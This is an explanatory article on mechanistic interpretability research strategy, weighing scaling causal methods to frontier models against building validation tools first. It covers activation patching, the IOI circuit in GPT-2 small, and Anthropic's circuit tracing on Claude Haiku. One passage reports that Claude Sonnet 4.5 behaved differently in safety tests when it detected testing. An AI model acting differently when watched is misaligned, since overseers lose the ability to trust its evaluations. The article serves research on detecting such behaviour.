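# Scaling causal interpretability to frontier models or building validation first: the dispute over research strategy

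## The two strategies and what they disagree about

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because developers make neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, without writing down the rules the networks follow. Instead, a training procedure adjusts billions of numerical settings until the network performs well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

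Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the internal steps that produce a model's behaviour. Much of this research studies language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it uses causal methods, in which a researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect on the output. These methods sometimes give wrong or incomplete answers. Researchers can apply them now to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and correct errors as they surface, or they can first use systems whose workings they already know to establish when the methods are reliable.

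### Reading a model and changing it

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. Activations vary with the input, while the settings fixed in training stay the same. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers for every token and adds its own result to that list. The final list is therefore roughly a sum of contributions, and anyone with a copy of the model can record, delete or replace one contribution and run the model again. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, the researcher Atticus Geiger contrasts this freedom with the study of weather and brains, where even basic interventions are expensive and difficult.

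The simpler approach is to read the model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from those activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

An unlabelled fuse box presents the same problem. Suppose one switch is warm whenever the kitchen light is on. It may feed the light, or it may feed the oven, which people tend to use at the same hours. Turning the switch off is a better test, because if the light goes out, the switch carried current that the light needed. But this test can also mislead. The switch may feed the hall as well, and a light with a second supply would stay on, making its usual switch look irrelevant.

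Researchers can intervene on a network in several ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a vector, a chosen list of numbers, to the activations to strengthen or suppress a concept. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. Geiger illustrates the reasoning with a network that adds three numbers, hypothesized to add the first two, store the result and then add the third. For the input 1, 2, 3, the stored result would be 3 and the answer 6. For 4, 5, 6, the stored result would be 9. If the hypothesis holds and the researcher has found the right place, moving the stored activation from the second run into the first should change the answer from 6 to 12. One success is weak evidence, so the case for the hypothesis rests on many such swaps, each giving the answer it predicted.

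### Features, circuits and faithfulness

In a real language model, it is rarely obvious which part to swap. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to find better units. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded and leads, found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Geiger objects to the data SAEs are trained on. An SAE learns only from activations that occur when the model runs undisturbed. These contain no information about what an intervention would do, so he sees no reason to expect a causal account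 to emerge from them.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with a feature for capitals leads the model to answer Austin.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. No instrument measures it directly, and in their survey Barez and colleagues warn against several substitutes. An SAE may reproduce the activations accurately by a different route from the model's own. A circuit may suffice for the behaviour on the test examples but omit back-up pathways or unusual cases. A feature may have a clear meaning to a human reader but play no part in what the model does next. Another problem is identifiability, which is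 whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

Researchers can check an interpretability method by testing it where they already know the answer. One way is to use a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a certain behaviour, and see whether the method finds it. Another is a null test, in which researchers run the method on a system that lacks the mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and check that it detects nothing. Model organisms, null tests, shared benchmarks and independent replication make up the validation infrastructure that the two strategies disagree about.

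### The case for each strategy

Few researchers hold either strategy in pure form, and the two described here are reconstructed from published positions that tend to combine elements of both. Anthropic is the clearest example. It has applied SAEs and circuit tracing to its commercial models, and it has also run an exercise, described by Amodei, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Several of those teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Geiger wants to scale interpretability up, but also wants benchmarks and success criteria that researchers fix in advance. Separating the strategies sharply is still useful, because money and researchers' time spent on one are not available for the other.

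The first argument for scaling now is urgency. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he considers it unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work. Advocates can also make a scientific argument, that some of the behaviours that matter most for safety appear in pronounced form only in the latest models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of judging research by its usefulness, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose conduct in safety tests depended on signs that it was being tested. The essay counts Sonnet 4.5 among the best available stand-ins for future models with the same tendency. To correct for this tendency, researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts that indicated a test and on prompts that indicated a real user, and subtracted it while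 the model ran. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda stresses that this method was crude but seems to have made the tests usable again. On this view, if the field had waited for a complete and validated theory of how the model detects tests, it would have had nothing to offer when the problem arose.

Advocates of validation first can point to a dispute about a far simpler system. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network that had learned group operations, which generalize operations such as addition. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. Peer review had caught none of this. If careful researchers can go wrong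 on a small network with a precise mathematical task, a plausible account of a frontier model deserves considerably less confidence, because the model is vastly larger and nobody can write down what the correct answer would look like.

Existing validation checks do not remove the difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, describes what common validation measures leave untested. An activation swap may change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, so that the measured effect is real but the explanation is wrong. Conversely, an ablation may have no effect only because the model spreads the relevant structure over many parts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour,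 and concludes that none currently meets all three criteria. These ratings are judgements rather than experimental results, but they agree with *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review which argues that without common evaluation techniques the field's results rest on human interpretation.

Lan and colleagues make modest requests: null baselines, tests on fresh data, publication of negative cases, and a shared platform for replications and criticisms. They argue that the community now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They say they are not criticising how it currently works, and they consider its free-form early years beneficial.

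### Four premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would also bet strongly that interpretability will reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If the longer estimate is right, the tools will arrive years after the systems they are meant to examine. Amodei concludes that the work must speed up, and he suggests that export controls on chips could provide another year or two. But the same estimates can also be used to argue for validation, because people who must make decisions about powerful systems with immature tools have a greater need to know which readings to disregard. A short timeline supports scaling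 now only if using the tools will expose their errors.

Whether use exposes a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A researcher who steers a model with the wrong vector will often notice, because the behaviour fails to change or the text degenerates. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and believes the model is safe, when the circuit is in the other 70%. The team might not discover the mistake until the model deceives someone. Interventions can also fail unnoticed, for instance when a vector that worked on the test set damages the model's behaviour on different inputs after release. Relying on use to correct mistakes is therefore reasonable when they soon cause visible failures, but it is a poor plan for catching problems that researchers have missed.

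The next premise concerns test models, and the scaling side has the stronger objection to it. Validation needs a known answer, which comes from small networks or deliberately planted behaviours. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that there is no guarantee that results will apply to larger, more advanced architectures. Barez and colleagues likewise find that research aimed at complete understanding still draws its results mainly from small, controlled settings. A method might pass every test on such models and then fail on a frontier model, where the behaviour was not planted and may be spread over many components, so success on a model organism is weak evidence of success elsewhere. Failure is still a fairly strong reason to doubt a method, because the mechanism is present and the researchers know what to look for, unless the artificial training made the behaviour unusually hard to find.

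The last premise they disagree about is what the result is for, and this may explain more of the dispute than the participants acknowledge. Two researchers can agree on how often a method errs and still disagree on whether to use it, because one wants ideas for further experiments and the other wants grounds for releasing a model.

### Three uses, three standards of proof

The least demanding use of an interpretability method is to generate hypotheses. An SAE feature that seems to respond to flattery gives a researcher something to test, and if it turns out to respond to exclamation marks, the researcher has lost only an afternoon. A method that is usually wrong can still be useful here if its leads are easy to check and include some that other methods miss. Its results must still be treated only as leads. For automated analyses, Barez and colleagues want regulators to separate hypotheses,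 which they class as weak evidence, from findings that have passed human or causal checks.

Researchers can also use a result to guide an intervention and then measure its effect, as in the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They need not know why the intervention works, but they must show that it changes the behaviour as intended, on inputs other than those used to build it, without serious damage elsewhere. They also need to compare it with simpler methods. Geiger complains that work on steering often omits the two obvious ones, training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour and asking for that behaviour in the prompt. He had not yet seen a setting in which steering was clearly better.

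The most demanding use is assurance, which means persuading other people, such as a company's leadership, a regulator or a hospital, that a model is safe enough. Lan and colleagues have this use in mind when they write that stakeholders in medicine, autonomous systems and finance cannot certify the field's findings. Interpretability also promises most here, because behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. But a claim of absence requires a known rate of missed problems, an account of how much of the model the analysis covered, and evidence that rules out rival explanations, all of which are hard to establish with current methods. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting claims to what the researchers examined. A report would say that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the highest attribution scores (the top tenth, in their example),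 not that none exists.

In practice, an experiment done for one use can end up serving another. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was an intervention with a measurable effect, but its purpose was to make safety tests informative, and the results of those tests feed into judgements about whether a model is safe. A standard that is adequate for the intervention may not be adequate for those judgements. Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting deception, power-seeking and other flaws. That use falls under assurance, and he expects such scans to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models. He does not claim that the methods are ready, and in the same essay he advises governments against requiring such scans for now, because he considers the practice too undeveloped for a law to state what companies should do.

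## 2022–2024: causal analysis of small models and its first known errors

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues from the non-profit Redwood Research and UC Berkeley published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which they believed was the largest attempt so far to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They studied GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019 and that was already tiny by 2022 standards. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test case, and researchers learned much of what they know about the errors of causal methods from it. Some still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses sparse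 features to examine why GPT-2 small gets some IOI sentences wrong.

### Activation patching on one sentence

An example of an IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, so it is positive when the correct name scores higher. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

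To find out which components produce this preference, a researcher needs a second prompt that differs in the relevant respect and as little as possible otherwise. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do, because the right answer is then "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and save the activations.
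2. Run it on the altered (corrupted) prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as a single attention head, with the one saved from the clean run.

If LD is the logit difference, always calculated as Mary minus John, the normalised effect of the component is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so patching this one component closes half the gap. A value of 1 means full restoration, 0 means no effect, and a negative value suggests that the component works against the right answer. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter.

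The heads that patching identifies depend on how its effect is measured and which words are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary", partly because a head that promotes all names equally leaves the difference unchanged. In their corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and patching scored by probability missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer. The choice of words to corrupt mattered even more. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject, patching scored by logit difference detected only one of the three heads that write the answer, but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they instead altered the two names in the opening clause.

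Zhang and Nanda also tested an older way of corrupting a prompt, which adds random noise to the representation of the key words. With this method, one early attention head that helps with the task appeared to harm it. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they offer some tentative evidence. On clean prompts, the heads that produce the answer gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

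### The IOI circuit and the tests it failed

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant that changes what one component sends to another without changing its other connections. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The main route finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition heads" move this information to the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to "John". "Name mover heads" then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

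Two more classes give the model a second way to detect the repetition, and another, the "negative name movers", makes the right answer less likely. The team speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident and so limit the penalty when it is wrong. The seventh class consists of backup heads.

To test the circuit, the team replaced the activation of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The team left the MLPs intact, so the result shows that the chosen heads are nearly sufficient when combined with the model's MLPs.

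A second test, completeness, asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after damage. The researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares their average logit differences:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this score should be small for every set K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for damaging sets, they found some with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

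A simpler version of the 26-head circuit, without the back-up and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. Yet removing parts at random easily showed that the simpler version was incomplete. Judged on faithfulness alone, the poorer account would therefore have ranked higher. This was an early sign that different circuits can explain the same behaviour, as researchers documented in later years.

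The account did support a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This is better evidence than the faithfulness score, because the team had not fitted the circuit to these sentences. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also left much unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do and what the MLPs contribute. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the behaviour. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, suggested that its behaviour was more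 complex.

### Automating the search

Finding the circuit took a great deal of manual work, which was an obstacle to studying larger models. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the most laborious step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a network of connected components and works from the output back towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predictions drift from the original ones. If the additional drift is below a threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit, and a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

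One run of ACDC on IOI took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and returned nine heads that were together sufficient for the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but the run missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC recovered those too, along with many heads that the manual analysis did not include. These may be false positives or real parts of the circuit that people had overlooked. Comparison with the manual analysis cannot settle this, because that analysis also relied on patching experiments, and Conmy and colleagues say that their "ground truth" is not fully reliable.

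"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", the 2023 paper that introduced ACDC, included an early null test. The researchers shuffled weights inside a trained network so that it lost the behaviour under study, then applied ACDC and two rival methods. The rivals could still partly fit a circuit to the scrambled network, at least in some settings, which suggested that they were more prone than ACDC to reporting circuits that do not exist.

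### How the choice of test decides what is found

The three runs described above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, as ACDC does. The first direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric, and they use logic gates to explain why.

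Two components, A and B, might both be on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. In one network the output is on if either component is on, and in another it is on only if both are.

| Network | Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Restore A alone in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | B is still on, so the output stays on and A looks irrelevant | A is on, so the output returns and the test finds A |
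| A AND B | A is off, so the output disappears and the test finds A | B is still off, so the output stays off and A looks irrelevant |

A researcher who only corrupts activations will miss both parts of the OR network, and one who only restores them will miss both parts of the AND network. Both patterns occur in real transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like part of an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like part of an OR.

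Using both tests solves the problem for these two networks but not in general. Suppose the output is on whenever at least two of three components are on. Corrupting one component leaves two on, so the output stays on. Restoring one after all three are corrupted leaves the other two off, so the output stays off. Every component matters, but neither test finds any of them unless the researcher patches several at once. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so Wang and colleagues could only sample sets in their completeness test.

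Automated search can also miss part of a mechanism. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate, then ran ACDC on it. The algorithm removed the first head it examined because the second kept the output on. It then kept the second head because removing both would have changed the output. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but omits one of the two heads, and the search order determines which one.

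### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small when they switched off all three name mover heads at once to check that they had missed nothing. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the team added eight of them to the circuit as back-ups. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness.

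The guess that dropout causes this compensation looks incomplete at best. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss, and they compared this to the Hydra regrowing its heads. They studied factual recall, so the effect was not limited to IOI either.

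Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about the hydra effect. They report that compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution in the work of McGrath and colleagues, and argue that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. The IOI result is less reassuring, because a 5% loss would hardly identify the three heads that normally write the answer. Wang and colleagues knew about these heads only because they had first traced the heads' direct effect on the output.

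Advocates of either strategy can cite this episode. Researchers found the problem by using the method on a real model, where it gave a surprising result. But they could make sense of that result only because they already had a detailed account of what those heads did.

### Subspaces and dormant pathways

The hydra effect makes important components look unimportant. In 2023 researchers described an error in the opposite direction, which is harder to notice because the intervention succeeds. It concerns subspace patching, where a researcher swaps only part of a component's activation, often its value along a single direction. The motive is sound, because models seem to store concepts along directions and not in whole components. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is

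patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where act_B is the activation on the prompt being changed, and p_A and p_B are the values of the two prompts' activations along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how swapping activations along a single direction can mislead. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although changing it would affect later parts. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the component plays no part in the model's different answers. Swapping the whole activation between prompts confirms this, because the second number remains 0.

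The researcher could also patch only along the diagonal between the two axes. Both prompts have a value along the diagonal because of the first number. Replacing B's value with A's adds (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). Changing the second number from 0 to 1 activates a dormant pathway that neither prompt uses. Later parts of the model respond, and the output can change just as it would if the researcher had found where the model stores the concept.

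Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search one MLP layer of GPT-2 small for a direction that would change the model's answer on IOI when patched. They found one that appeared to hold information about the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole layer.

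The layer may instead really hold the information twice, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in practically every MLP layer between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component doesn't settle the question either. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a second direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated with further experiments, also had a larger effect than patching the full activation at its site. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but distinguishing a spurious direction from a genuine one requires knowledge of the surrounding circuit.

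This bears on the hope that using an explanation will expose its mistakes. Makelov and colleagues connect their result to fact editing, in which researchers change a few weights so that a model gives, for instance, a new location for a landmark. Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not appear to store the fact. A dormant pathway would explain this. Someone who only wanted the edit to work would then have no sign that the explanation behind it was false.

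### Scores that move with the set-up

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared ways of switching off, or ablating, the model components outside a circuit. They found that the circuit's faithfulness score was highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the method. They concluded that the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation method partly defines the task the circuit must perform.

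Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues got 79% for their version of the circuit, a logit difference of 3.24 against the model's 4.11. They used 50 sentences from a single template and activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages. Neither figure is wrong, but with a threshold of 85%, for example, the circuit would pass in the first evaluation and fail in the second.

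### Building models with known answers

By this time the field was testing its tools against circuits that people had found with similar tools. The IOI circuit has since developed another flaw as a benchmark, because an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

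One response was to build models whose workings were known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The weights are not learned through training, so researchers know what every part does. The programs are simple, such as reversing a list or calculating what share of the symbols so far are an "x". The resulting models are less realistic than trained ones, and the compiler's developers say that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way.

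*InterpBench* (2024) tries to recover some of that realism by training its models. The method starts from a known program and assigns each of its steps to a component of an ordinary transformer. During training, it repeatedly swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network unless the output changes as it would in the program. It also penalises any influence from components outside the intended circuit; without this stricter condition, the training failed to produce the right circuits. In the resulting collection of 86 small transformers, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than one of its older rivals and about as well as a newer gradient-based method.

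Researchers can use these models to test whether a method misses real connections or reports false ones, which no experiment on GPT-2 can do with certainty. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on such easy cases will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. The results of Conmy and colleagues complicate that inference. They scored ACDC on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the known circuit and 0.5 is what guessing would give. On two Tracr models, it scored 0.68 and 0.20 when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, and 1 on both when it used zeros. On IOI, corrupted activations did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.54 for zeros. A researcher who had chosen the setting by testing on compiled models would therefore have used the worse one on GPT-2.

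InterpBench is also limited because each of its models runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks at once to predict one word. A method can therefore do well on the benchmark without having to separate the target mechanism from others active on the same input.

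## 2024–2025: causal tracing in a production model and the case for scaling now

While other researchers built small transformers with known mechanisms, Anthropic applied its methods to its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In March 2025, two papers extended this work from features to circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The two papers offer some of the best evidence for scaling now, and they also report openly how often the method fails.

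### Building a readable stand-in

A dictionary of features does not explain how one feature leads to another. Amodei recalls a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after Anthropic strengthened its feature for the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the output, but not through which steps. The main obstacle to tracing those steps was the MLPs. An SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, and a neuron's output is not proportional to its input, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on what else is active.

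Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed a way round this, called a transcoder. Unlike an SAE, it takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. Anthropic's variant is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the model's running list of numbers at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimated MLP output at layer L is

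D(1→L) a(1) + D(2→L) a(2) + … + D(L→L) a(L)

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→L) holds the weights with which they write to layer L. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the real output, and penalises the CLT for using many features at once. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

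Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a "replacement model". Its small errors add up, because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose CLT was less accurate. The normalised reconstruction error, which is 0 for a perfect copy, was 21.7% for Haiku's CLT and about 11.5% for the research model's.

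To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's estimate, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error terms force it to, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The benefit is simpler arithmetic. The direct contribution of feature s to feature t is now

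contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of all such contributions. With invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 3 to it.

### The attribution graph and its tests

These contributions are the connections in an "attribution graph" of the prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm estimates each node's influence on the output along all paths and keeps the most influential nodes. By default, this removes about nine in ten nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and manually group those that seem to do the same job. Error terms have no incoming connections, so tracing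 stops when it reaches one.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

Some of these predictions cannot fail, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effect of one feature on another follows from how the researchers calculated the graph. If the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will reduce B almost by definition. The effects on C and the word are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

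### From Dallas to Sacramento

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku takes the two steps, although a shortcut that skips Texas operates at the same time.

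The team settled the labels and groupings before running the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They first suppressed each group in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

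The second test replaced the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though places that are not US states required a stronger intervention.

The logic is the same as in Geiger's three-number example. The swap shows, as a probe could not, that Haiku's answer can depend on the information about Texas and that later parts of the model can use a different state in its place. The answer "Sacramento" is also more informative than "Los Angeles" would have been, because it means the model was still retrieving a capital.

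The experiment does not show how much of the normal answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut. A strong intervention can show that a pathway is able to affect the answer without showing how much it usually contributes. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their values, because setting them to zero changed too little, and they often injected new features well above their typical strength. They suspect that their features capture the mechanisms incompletely. Such strong interventions could also activate pathways that are normally dormant, a problem Makelov and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, although the sensible answers make a pure accident unlikely.

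The experiment also does not explain how Haiku gets from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but do not guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

### What exploration can find

The Texas step was easy to guess, so the Dallas case mostly demonstrates that the method works. The rhyming case is a better argument for exploring large models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, although the team had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". Steering towards another word worked only at the line break. The team found such features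 in about half of the poems it examined, and cannot tell whether Haiku did no planning in the rest or the CLT failed to detect it.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more complex. When a graph is useful, a trained reader can spot its main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within an hour or two, though validation can take longer. The researchers say many results surprised them, but they did not register their expectations beforehand or make a blinded comparison.

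Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a smaller example of such a lead. When told it is a preschool student, Haiku says it doesn't know the square root of 27, although it normally answers correctly. A single graph suggested that features for speaking as a child strengthen the "I don't know" response. When a researcher strengthened one of these features threefold and asked Haiku its age, Haiku said it was five. Anthropic asks readers to treat this like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Such results are enough to generate hypotheses, and large models supply phenomena that smaller ones may lack. Lindsey and colleagues found, for instance, that representations shared across languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller model.

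### How often the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The estimate measures how often the researchers learned something, and it is unknown how often they were wrong within that quarter.

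In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to compare the influence between features in the graph with the effect of ablating one feature on another. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. In a broader test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did not improve the match and if anything made it slightly worse, so adding features will not necessarily make the explanations more faithful.

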